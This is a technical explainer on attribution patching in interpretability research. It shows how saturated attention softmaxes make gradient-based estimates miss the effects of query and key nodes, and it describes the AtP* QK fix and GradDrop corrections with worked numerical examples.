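# How saturated attention hides components from attribution patching, and the query-key correction in AtP*

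## Activation patching, its gradient shortcut, and attention

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a given behaviour. Researchers use it mostly on large language models, in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. It is a fast approximation to activation patching, a slower but more trustworthy experiment in which a researcher changes one part of the model and measures the effect on the output. The approximation relies on a gradient, which can be close to zero inside an attention head (the component that moves information between words) even where changing the part would change the output a great deal. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) described this failure in the Google DeepMind paper AtP* and proposed a correction, the QK fix, which recomputes the head's attention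 instead of using the gradient there.

### Replacing one part of a run

Activation patching needs two prompts. In one pair that Kramár and colleagues use, the first prompt has "City: Barcelona" on one line and "Country:" on the next, and a competent model continues with "Spain". The second prompt has Beijing in place of Barcelona, and the right continuation is "China". The Barcelona prompt is the clean prompt, the one on which the behaviour of interest occurs. The Beijing prompt is the noise prompt, which supplies only the replacement values. Each place name is a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one unit), so the two prompts line up position by position. Any difference inside the model between the two runs must therefore come from the city.

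A node is one internal quantity that a researcher can replace, such as the output of one neuron at the position of "Barcelona". To patch a node, the researcher runs the model on the noise prompt and stores the node's value, then runs it on the clean prompt and overwrites the node with the stored value. Everything that depends on the node recomputes, and the rest of the run stays as it was. The effect of the node is the metric after the replacement minus the metric before it:

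$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\text{clean run with } n \text{ set to its noise value}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\text{clean run}\big)$$

The metric $\mathcal{L}$ can be any single number that tracks the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the correct next token. Suppose the model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt, so the metric is 0.105. If replacing one node cuts that probability to 0.3, the metric rises to 1.204 and the node's effect is about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the effect is zero. When there are many prompt pairs of the same type, one averages each node's effect over the pairs, then ignores the sign to rank nodes by importance.

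Patching can also go the other way. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the gradient shortcut under that name, mostly inserts clean activations into a run on the contrasting prompt. The two directions can give different results. If either of two nodes is enough to produce the behaviour, putting noise into one of them changes nothing, whereas restoring one of them in a run on the contrasting prompt brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both nodes, noise in one is enough to remove it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. The effect $I(n)$ defined above always measures the result of patching noise into a clean run.

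In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call activation patching the gold standard for this kind of causal claim, but it can take too much compute. Each node needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output, and all these passes must be repeated for every prompt pair. This is practical for whole layers and short prompts but not for neurons, because each neuron counts as a separate node at each token position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. At ten forward passes a second, measuring all of them for a single prompt pair would take more than eight years.

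### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. Write $a$ for a node's value on the clean prompt, $a'$ for its value on the noise prompt, and $\delta = a' - a$ for the difference. Let $f(x)$ be the metric on the clean prompt when the node takes the value $x$ and the later layers recompute. The true effect is then $f(a') - f(a)$, and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

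$$f(a') = f(a) + \delta^{\top}\nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature of the metric at $a$. Subtracting $f(a)$ from both sides and dropping everything after the first-order term leaves the AtP estimate:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

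Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the node's activation by the gradient of the metric at the original activation. If a node's two coordinates change by 0.5 and −1.0, and the gradients are 0.2 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × 0.3 = −0.2. When Kramár and colleagues average over several prompt pairs, they first take the absolute value of each pair's estimate so that positive and negative estimates do not cancel.

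AtP is faster than activation patching because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks. One backward pass computes the derivative of a single output number with respect to every intermediate quantity in the model. A forward pass on the noise prompt gives all the replacement values, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives all the original values, and a backward pass on the clean prompt gives all the gradients. Together, these three passes give an estimate for every node. Nanda compares the two methods on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. AtP takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward one, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

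The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. Zhang and Wang identify the dropped curvature term as the main source of error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which scores components with the same formula, notes that when the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero, the score is small however much the activation matters.

How closely the estimates track measured effects varies by component and by model. Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model must work out who receives an object. They agreed well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poorly for the residual stream (the running sum through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another) and for the first MLP layer (MLP layers hold the model's neurons). A linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the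 whole residual stream at a position is a large change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects in one of them, π0.5 (Pearson r = 0.089, p = 0.49). Because π0.5 differs considerably from a text-only transformer, this result should not count heavily against AtP in language models, but it does mean that good agreement in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another.

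### Where the formula came from

The formula predates its use in interpretability. It comes from work on reducing the computation in image-recognition networks by finding calculations they could do without. In that setting the replacement value is zero, so $\delta = -a$ and the estimate is, up to sign, the activation times its gradient. *PerforatedCNNs* (Figurnov, Ibraimova et al., 2015) used this product to decide at which positions in an image a network could skip its computation. It called the product the "impact" of a position, and its equation already contains the general form, in which the gradient multiplies the difference, replacement value minus original value.

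In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) faced the same choice as Kramár and colleagues did later. The best criterion they could think of, which they called the oracle, was to delete each feature map in turn and record the change in loss. This was too slow even for VGG-16, which has 4,224 feature maps, so they used the first-order Taylor term instead. They note that the Taylor criterion removes the parts for which the gradient is almost flat.

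Three years later, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the score to attention in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ranking whole heads using one forward and one backward pass per example. Following that ranking, they removed up to 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from Google's BERT language model with no noticeable loss in performance. So a score that treats a flat gradient as a sign of unimportance can work quite well for pruning, where the aim is to remove many low-scoring parts together. Nanda's version keeps the arithmetic but changes the replacement value from zero to the activation on a contrasting prompt. It is also used for a different purpose, to list the parts that matter, and a flat gradient can keep an important part off that list.

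### Checking the top of the list

Nanda recommended using AtP to generate hypotheses and activation patching to test them. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They sort the nodes by the absolute value of the estimate, largest first, then measure each node in that order by activation patching, a step they call verification. This is practical because it takes a few hundred or a few thousand forward passes instead of billions.

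Verification catches false positives but can miss false negatives. A false positive is a node with a high estimate and a small true effect. Measuring it wastes one forward pass but reveals the error. A false negative is a node with a large true effect and a low estimate, so researchers find it only if they measure far enough down the list. If the most important node in the model is ranked 50,000th, finding it takes 50,000 measurements, and a researcher who stops at 1,000 won't know that anything is missing.

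For this reason, Kramár and colleagues judge a method by how many forward passes it takes to find and verify the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects, rather than by its average error. The count includes the compute used for the estimates. A method can get thousands of magnitudes wrong and still do well on this measure, as long as it ranks the important nodes near the top.

Verifying more components has limited benefit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, treat measuring the largest estimates as a strong baseline under a fixed budget, but point out that a component with a large estimated effect doesn't necessarily have a large error. In their GPT-2 example, four components account for 80% of the total error. If such a component has a low score, verification that starts with the highest scores will reach it late or not at all.

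### Inside an attention head

Whether a node can become a false negative depends on what lies between it and the output, and for two parts of an attention head the next step is a sharply curved function. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the form of attention that language models built on the transformer architecture still use in its essentials. A layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each of them a shorter vector. In a language model, the head then computes its output at position $t$ from the tokens up to and including $t$:

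1. It takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The result is the attention logit, $s_{tj} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$.
2. It applies the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights, $w_{tj} = e^{s_{tj}} / \sum_m e^{s_{tm}}$.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights, $z_t = \sum_j w_{tj} v_j$. A last learned matrix maps this output back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in.

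For example, if three positions have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value at the first position gets about two thirds of the weight in the output. In the Barcelona prompt, a head at the final position could copy information from "Barcelona" in this way if its query matches the key there better than it matches the other keys.

Vaswani and colleagues divided the query-key dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so a typical product of 64-dimensional vectors is around 8 in size. Scaling brings the typical logit back to around 1 under those assumptions, but a trained head can learn queries and keys that match far more strongly than random vectors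 would.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe two separable functions of an attention head. Its queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values and output matrix determine what it carries over from them. Kramár and colleagues use the same division when they patch these parts individually, treating each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate nodes.

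| Node replaced | What changes inside the head |
|---|---|
| Query at position $t$ | All the weights at position $t$, and no others |
| Key at position $j$ | One logit for every query at $j$ or later, and through the softmax all the weights of those queries |
| Value at position $j$ | No weights; only the content that later outputs take from $j$ |
| Output at position $t$ | Nothing earlier in the head; the new output goes straight on to the rest of the model |

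A value enters the output through a plain weighted sum, so within the head its effect is exactly linear and a gradient describes it correctly. A query or key never appears in that sum. It can reach the output only by changing the weights, and the chain rule therefore routes its gradient through them:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_t} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{tj}}\,\frac{\partial w_{tj}}{\partial q_t}$$

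The gradient for a key has the same form, summed over all the queries that can attend to it. In both cases the last factor is a derivative of the softmax at the clean prompt's logits, and it is close to zero when the head puts nearly all its attention weight on one token.

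## Why a saturated softmax gives a near-zero estimate

For one query in one head, let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the attention weights on the $T$ positions the query can read, and let $s_1, \dots, s_T$ be the corresponding attention logits. Each logit is linear in the query when the keys are fixed, and linear in its key when the query is fixed. A gradient therefore predicts the change in the logits exactly, however large the patch is, so any error inside the head comes from the softmax.

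### The derivative of the softmax

Each weight is $p_i = e^{s_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$. The logit $s_j$ enters every weight through $Z$, but it enters the numerator of only one weight, its own. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Written as a matrix, the softmax Jacobian (the table of all these derivatives) is

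$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

The softmax Jacobian has diagonal entries $p_j(1-p_j)$ and off-diagonal entries $-p_ip_j$, where $p_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. Raising one logit increases that position's weight and lowers the others in proportion to their current size.

Now let $g_i$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight $p_i$. Because the head's output is $\sum_i p_i v_i$, this gradient is the dot product of the value $v_i$ with the metric's gradient at the head's output. By the chain rule, the gradient on a logit is

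$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i g_i\,p_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j) = p_j\,(g_j - b), \qquad b = p \cdot g = \sum_i p_i g_i$$

The quantity $b$ is the average of $g$ under the current attention weights. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) derive the same expression in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, but write out the values. In their version, $g_j - b$ is the dot product of the output gradient and $v_j - z$, where $v_j$ is the value at position $j$ and $z$ is the head's current output. A logit has a sizeable gradient only if its position already has some attention weight and the value there differs from the head's output.

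When one weight approaches 1, no position has both a substantial weight $p_j$ and a substantial difference $g_j - b$. Suppose $p_1$ is close to 1. Every other position has a weight of at most $1-p_1$, which is tiny. Position 1 has a large weight, but the average $b$ is then almost equal to $g_1$, so $g_1 - b$ is tiny. If $R_g$ is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of $g$, every logit gradient has magnitude at most $(1-p_1)R_g$.

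Take again the head with logits of 2, 1 and 0. With $g = (1, 0, -1)$, the logit gradients are 0.28, −0.14 and −0.14. Multiplying the logits by four changes the weights to 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the gradients shrink to 0.0183, −0.0176 and −0.0007. The largest is now about 15 times smaller, although $g$ is the same and the head could still redirect its attention with the same consequences. (The logit gradients are also zero when all positions have identical values, as *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves, so a zero gradient on its own does not establish saturation.)

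The query's gradient is the sum of the logit gradients, each multiplied by its key and divided by $\sqrt d$. *Echo* (2026) writes the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query as $V^{\top} S K/\sqrt{d}$, where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values and $S$ is the softmax Jacobian, which it identifies as a covariance. The product $V^{\top} S K$ measures how keys and values vary together when positions are drawn at random in proportion to their attention weights. When nearly every draw lands on the same position, the keys and values barely vary, so the derivative is close to zero.

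The AtP estimate for a patched query has the same structure. If the patch changes logit $j$ by $\delta_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{AtP}}(q) = \sum_j p_j\,(g_j - b)\,\delta_j$$

which is the covariance of $g$ and $\delta$ under the attention weights. Its size is at most $(1-p_1)\,R_g\,R_\delta$, where $R_\delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. At a weight of 0.999, each unit of $R_\delta$ therefore adds at most a thousandth of $R_g$ to the estimate. Moving all the attention from the position with the highest $g$ to the one with the lowest would change the metric by the whole of $R_g$, if the rest of the model responds linearly.

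Zero is the correct estimate in one case, the query of a prompt's first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always exactly 1 and patching the query changes nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient on this query is exactly zero.

Keys are more complicated, because a key's gradient sums contributions from every query that can attend to it. A key that hundreds of queries attend to can therefore have a larger gradient than its neighbours even if each query contributes little. In a one-billion-parameter language model that Chen and colleagues trained, the key gradients spiked sharply at the first token, where attention often concentrates, while the query gradients stayed comparatively flat across positions. The experiment compared gradients of the training loss, summed over a batch, at different positions. It did not test whether the gradient at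 the first token predicts the effect of patching its key.

### One key and a sigmoid

Patching the key at position $j$ changes a single logit for each query. As Kramár and colleagues note, the softmax then reduces to a sigmoid. With $C$ standing for the sum of $e^{s_m}$ over all the other positions, which stays constant,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + C} = \sigma(s_j - \log C), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

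The sigmoid $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens as its output approaches 0 or 1. Its slope, $p_j(1-p_j)$, peaks at 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 when the weight is 0.999. The argument $s_j - \log C$ equals $\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$, the log-odds of the weight.

This makes it possible to calculate exactly how far the estimate is off for one query and one key. Suppose the patch changes the logit by $\delta$ and the weight by $\Delta p$. The other weights all shrink or grow by a common factor, so together they change by $-\Delta p$ and keep their proportions. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $g$ over those other positions, in the same proportions. If one recomputes the attention weights and uses the gradient only from the weights onward, the effect of the patch is

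$$\Delta p\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

AtP gives $\delta\,p_j(g_j - b)$ for the same patch. Since $b = p_jg_j + (1-p_j)\bar g$, this equals

$$\delta\,p_j(1-p_j)\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

Dividing the first by the second, and dropping the subscript on $p$, leaves

$$\frac{\text{effect with attention recomputed}}{\text{AtP estimate}} = \frac{\Delta p}{p(1-p)\,\delta}$$

The ratio compares the slope of the sigmoid's secant from the starting point to the end point, $\Delta p/\delta$, with the slope of its tangent at the starting point, $p(1-p)$. The gradient $g$ cancels, so for a single query-key pair the relative error depends only on where the weight starts and how far the logit moves, not on the head's values or how strongly the metric responds to them. If $g_j = \bar g$, the ratio is undefined because the recomputed effect and the estimate are both zero.

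Writing the new weight in terms of the old one gives a form that is easier to calculate with:

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p(1-p)\,\delta} = \frac{e^{\delta} - 1}{\delta\,(1 - p + p\,e^{\delta})}$$

As $\delta$ goes to zero, the ratio goes to 1 for any starting weight, so AtP is accurate for small enough patches even in a saturated head. It becomes inaccurate when the patch is large compared with the distance over which the sigmoid's slope changes appreciably.

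The cancellation holds only for each query-key pair separately. When a key is patched, each query has its own ratio, and the total effect is a sum over queries. Patching a query shifts all its logits at once, and the overall ratio then depends on $g$ if there are three or more keys. With only two keys it doesn't depend on $g$, because two weights that sum to one depend only on the difference between their logits.

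### A worked example with two keys

Suppose a head has two keys, and the first key's logit is 6 higher than the second's on the clean prompt. The first key then gets a weight of $\sigma(6) = 0.998$. If a patch from the noise prompt lowers the gap to −4, that weight falls to $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$, a true change of −0.980.

The slope at the starting point is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025, and the logit gap changes by −10. The tangent therefore predicts a change of −0.025, which is about 40 times too small. Suppose that moving all of the head's attention from the first key to the second would raise the metric by 2. The patch then raises the metric by 1.96, but AtP estimates 0.05. A node whose effect AtP correctly estimates at 0.06 would rank higher, although its effect is more than 30 times smaller.

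The same calculation for other patches gives quite different errors:

| Logit gap, before → after | First key's weight | True change | Tangent's prediction | True ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → −4 | 0.998 → 0.018 | −0.980 | −0.025 | 39.7 |
| 6 → 0 | 0.998 → 0.500 | −0.498 | −0.015 | 33.6 |
| 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | −0.016 | −0.005 | 3.1 |
| 6 → 16 | 0.998 → 1.000 | +0.002 | +0.025 | 0.1 |
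| 0 → −10 | 0.500 → 0.000 | −0.500 | −2.500 | 0.2 |
| −4 → 6 | 0.018 → 0.998 | +0.980 | +0.177 | 5.5 |

If the patch leaves the head in the flat region, the estimate's error is small. When the gap falls from 6 to 4, the tangent estimate is wrong by a factor of three, but the weight hardly moves, so the node has little effect through this head. When the gap rises from 6 to 16, the estimate is ten times too large but still small. A saturated weight on the clean prompt is therefore not enough to produce a false negative.

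The linear estimate is too large when attention starts evenly split. The tangent is steepest at a weight of 0.5, so for a logit change of −10 it predicts that the weight will fall by 2.5, although it can fall by at most 0.5. This error is much less harmful in practice because verification exposes it.

Swapping the roles of the two prompts gives the last row. The two weights are the same as in the first row, but the gradient is now taken where the weight is 0.018. The curve is about seven times steeper there than at 0.998, so the estimate is 5.5 times too small instead of 40. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss a node that would rank quite high in the other.

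### How far a patch must move the logit

For a saturated weight $p$ to fall to one half, its logit must drop by the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a miss, the patch must therefore lower the logit by roughly this much or more, towards the steep part of the curve. This threshold is approximate because the sigmoid changes gradually. In the two-key example the log-odds are 6, but a drop of 4 already lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.881.

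An attention weight of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, so a patch must lower the log-odds by 2.2 to bring the weight down to one half. The tangent underestimates this drop in weight by a factor of 2. For a weight of 0.99, the log-odds are 4.6 and the factor is 11. For 0.999, they are 6.9 and the factor is 72. As the weight approaches 1, the underestimate gets worse for patches that do move the attention, but moving it takes a larger patch. Few patches may be large enough to move the most saturated heads, so those heads don't necessarily cause the most misses.

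Beyond the threshold, the ratio peaks and then slowly falls. With a starting gap of 6, it peaks at just under 45, when the logit has moved by about 8. After that, the weight can barely fall any further, while the tangent's prediction keeps growing in proportion to the patch.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, reach nearly the same threshold from a different question. They study methods that learn a direction in a model's residual stream and patch only the part of the activation that lies along it, and they want to know how such a patch can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Part of their explanation is that a learned direction can draw attention to a position that the model otherwise almost ignores. Their Proposition 8 considers one head whose other logits stay constant and whose weight on the patched position is $\alpha$. If the patch raises that position's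 logit by $\delta$, the new weight is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \delta\right)$$

They define $L = \log(1/\alpha)$ and show that if the logit change $\delta$ is at least $L + t$ for some positive $t$, the new weight is at least $\sigma(t)$. If $\delta$ is at most $L - t$, the new weight is at most $\sigma(-t - \log(1-\alpha))$, which is almost $\sigma(-t)$ for small $\alpha$. So attention stays low until $\delta$ gets close to $L$, and then rises.

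The exact log-odds threshold for reaching a weight of one half is $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is smaller than $L$ by $-\log(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the threshold is 4.595 and $L$ is 4.605, so the two nearly agree in the saturated range. Proposition 8 covers raising a low weight, whereas the two-key example lowers a high one. Replacing $\alpha$ with $1-p$, the total attention on all other positions, applies the result to the example and gives $\log(1/0.00247) = 6.0$.

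The proposition is not about attribution patching, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements help show how much the threshold can explain. In six small language models of up to one billion parameters, they found that their first-order description of attention held up well in the first layer that reads the patched position (median correlations of 0.93 to 0.99). They then ranked positions by how far a patch could push the logit beyond $L$, to predict where a learned direction's effect would run through attention. This ranking did no better than simple quantities such as the current attention weight. In many cases the largest rise in attention came in a later layer, whose inputs had also changed. Given the logit change, the threshold describes a single softmax exactly, but it is not enough to predict where attention will matter in a whole model.

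The number of tokens also matters, because every other key takes some weight from the leading one. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a key whose logit is 6 above all the others gets a weight of only 0.28. Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, shows that in general, if the largest logit exceeds the rest by $\Delta$, the other $T-1$ positions get a total weight of at most $(T-1)e^{-\Delta}$. With 1,024 positions and a lead of 12, that is about 0.006. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves, conversely, that a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ among $N$ keys requires a difference of at least $\log\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$ between the highest and lowest logits. For a weight of 0.99 among 1,024 keys, the difference must be at least 11.5.

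Two patches on the same head can therefore need very different logit changes to shift its attention. Suppose one key has a weight of 0.99 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally. Lowering the leading key's logit by 4.6 halves its attention and spreads the difference thinly over the other keys. For one of those keys to take half the attention by itself, its logit must rise by 11.5, and the tangent then underestimates the change in its weight by a factor of more than 4,000. In this example, the underestimate is worst for a key that gets almost no attention on the clean prompt but would receive much of the head's attention if it had its noise value.

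### Why trained heads reach the flat region

The division by $\sqrt d$ that Vaswani and colleagues introduced does not always keep a trained head out of the flat region. With 64-dimensional vectors, a gap of 6 between two logits requires a difference of 48 between the unscaled dot products, and training can produce differences this large by enlarging the matrices that create queries and keys. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) measured the largest singular value of the product of these two matrices, which is the most that the product can stretch a vector. In the first layer of two image-recognition transformers, training raised this value from about 0.8 to 61 in one model and 175 in the other. The increases were smaller in most of the deeper layers they examined.

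Several papers from 2026 describe the same growth in language models in terms of the lengths of the query and key vectors. If the keys stay fixed, doubling a query's length doubles all its logits and the gaps between them. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) therefore describes query length as an inverse temperature, meaning that attention gets sharper as it increases. *QUEST* (2026) adds that large keys can cause the related queries to grow too. *IMU-1* (2026), which draws on work from 2023, states that the softmax saturates when these lengths grow without limit during training.

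A common remedy is QK normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that, in a training run with a 400-million-parameter model, the largest attention logit rose and then plateaued at a lower value than in a run that clipped large logits instead. Normalization makes extreme saturation less likely but does not rule it out, because the model can still learn a scale factor that multiplies the normalized vectors. The largest logit is also an indirect measure of saturation, which depends on the gaps between a query's logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the attention weights unchanged. None of these papers reports those gaps for the heads of a finished model.

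Yoshihara's experiments have a similar limitation. He trained versions of GPT-2 Small under different constraints on the weight matrices, and both runs whose constraint let the attention matrices grow freely became unstable. He suggests softmax saturation as a plausible mechanism, but he did not measure logits or the spread of attention. He also notes that other training settings might have stabilised those runs.

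A head can saturate because its logits grow, and attention sinks give a reason why this could be useful. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that receives a great deal of attention whatever its content. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing when the prompt contains nothing relevant to it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), heads instead put their weight on an uninformative token, which leaves the rest of the computation nearly unchanged.

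The clearest evidence that this leads to weights near 1 comes from a toy task. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. He proves that a single attention layer can make its error on this task arbitrarily small only if, at every position without the trigger, its weight on the first token gets arbitrarily close to 1. For deeper models, he proves that at least one layer must have such a weight at one or more positions. Small models he trained on the task put nearly all the weight on the first token when no trigger was present. When he replaced the softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to one, the models still solved the task and the sink disappeared.

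The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo modelled it on heads that other researchers had found in full language models. In 2025, Barbero and colleagues described a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues found a head in Meta's Llama 2-7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code and attends to the first token in ordinary prose.

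Heads like these are natural candidates for false negatives. Suppose the noise prompt contains the trigger at some position and the clean prompt does not. On the clean prompt, the head attends almost entirely to the first token, so the gradient on its query is almost zero. Patching in the noise query would activate the head, but AtP would rank that query low however much the head then contributed. If the prompts are swapped, the gradient comes from a run in which the head is active, and the error depends on how concentrated the head's attention is in that run.

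It is less clear how many heads in full language models are saturated on a typical prompt. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3, using 64-token passages from Wikipedia without the start-of-text token that some models expect. The share was 73% in Pythia-1B, 92% in Llama-3.2-3B and 3% in Mistral-7B. Including the start token raised Mistral-7B's share to 98%, so the result can depend heavily on how a researcher prepares the prompt. Sinks are clearly common, but a head can pass the 0.3 threshold without being close to saturated. At a weight of 0.3, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25. The average also does not distinguish a head whose weight is always 0.4 from one whose weight is 0.99 on some tokens and near zero on others.

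Lovisotto and colleagues measured the gradient more directly in vision transformers. They split the gradient through an attention layer into a part that runs through the attention weights and a part that runs through the values. On the single image they used for this measurement, the first part was typically about 20 times smaller. They were studying attacks that place a small patch in an image to make the model misclassify it, and they argue that this difference is why attacks that follow the ordinary gradient mostly neglect the attention weights. Aiming the attack directly at the attention logits made it more effective, so the attention could move much further than the ordinary gradient suggested. The measurement does not show how much of the difference is due to saturation.

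Even heads that do saturate may not matter for the behaviour under study. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with a high average weight on the start-of-text token consistently has little impact. This fits the idea that these heads are resting, since removing a resting head takes away an output that was already close to nothing. But removal does not test what happens when a patched query or key sends the head's attention elsewhere. Activation patching does, and in Pythia-12B Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large measured effects but low estimates, often where the patch substantially changed an attention weight.

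## Saturation distinguished from other causes of a near-zero score

A query or key can have a near-zero AtP score even when its head is not saturated. This happens when the node hardly differs between the two prompts, when its effects along different routes through the model nearly cancel, or when the tokens the head attends to all carry similar values. Saturation and cancellation can both make AtP miss a large effect. In the other two cases, activation patching usually finds a small effect too, so the AtP score is a good estimate of the patching result, though some researchers think patching measures the wrong thing in those cases.

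### Queries and keys that hardly change

AtP multiplies a gradient by an activation difference, so the estimate is zero when that difference is zero. Activation patching also gives exactly zero in that case, because it replaces the node's value with an identical one. Zero differences are common because researchers choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

One of the clean prompts that Kramár and colleagues use is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Jessica". The noise prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". A language model's activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the activations before the replaced name are the same in both runs. A head that copies "Jessica" to the end of the sentence must match its query there with the key at "Jessica". The behaviour therefore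 depends on that key, but patching the key has zero effect because it is the same in both runs.

A query can also stay the same when the prompt changes. In the Barcelona prompt, the first layer computes its queries from the individual tokens, before any information has moved between positions, so only the query at the city's position differs. Kramár and colleagues note that a choice of prompts can leave a head's query unchanged, and they treat the head's output as a separate node partly because it still shows what the head contributes.

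A patch can also change a query a great deal without changing the attention, if it moves all the query's logits by the same amount. If patching a key moves its logit by only 0.1, the recomputed effect is within about 5% of the AtP estimate, whatever the key's starting attention weight.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A node can affect the output directly, through the residual stream alone, or indirectly, through later layers that use its contribution. Activation patching measures the sum of the two effects. If they have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated sum close to zero. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a failure unrelated to saturation.

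Suppose a patch raises the metric by 2.00 directly and lowers it by 1.80 through one later layer, for a total effect of 0.20. AtP gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, an error that any nonlinear function in the later layer could cause. The estimate is then 2.00 − 1.98 = 0.02, so a 10% error in one term makes the total 90% too small. Activation patching would measure 0.20, so the node is a false negative. If the true effects cancelled completely, activation patching would also measure zero.

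The correction for this in AtP* is GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes every path through that layer. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for node $n$ with layer $\ell$ removed, the new score for one prompt pair is

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

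The divisor is $L-1$ because removing the node's own layer always gives zero. In a model with 36 layers, the node in the example gets one estimate of 2.00 (with the opposing layer removed), one of zero, and 34 of 0.02. Its score is 2.68/35, or about 0.077. That is well below 0.20 but almost four times the AtP estimate, which may be enough to rank the node high enough to be verified.

GradDrop should barely change most other scores, since most nodes depend on few later layers. If only $K$ later layers matter to a node, its score cannot fall below $(L-K-1)/(L-1)$ of the AtP estimate. Kramár and colleagues also show that if every indirect path runs through just one later layer, the score rises whenever the direct part of the estimate is more than $2K+1$ times the whole estimate in size. The example meets this condition, since 2.00 exceeds 0.06.

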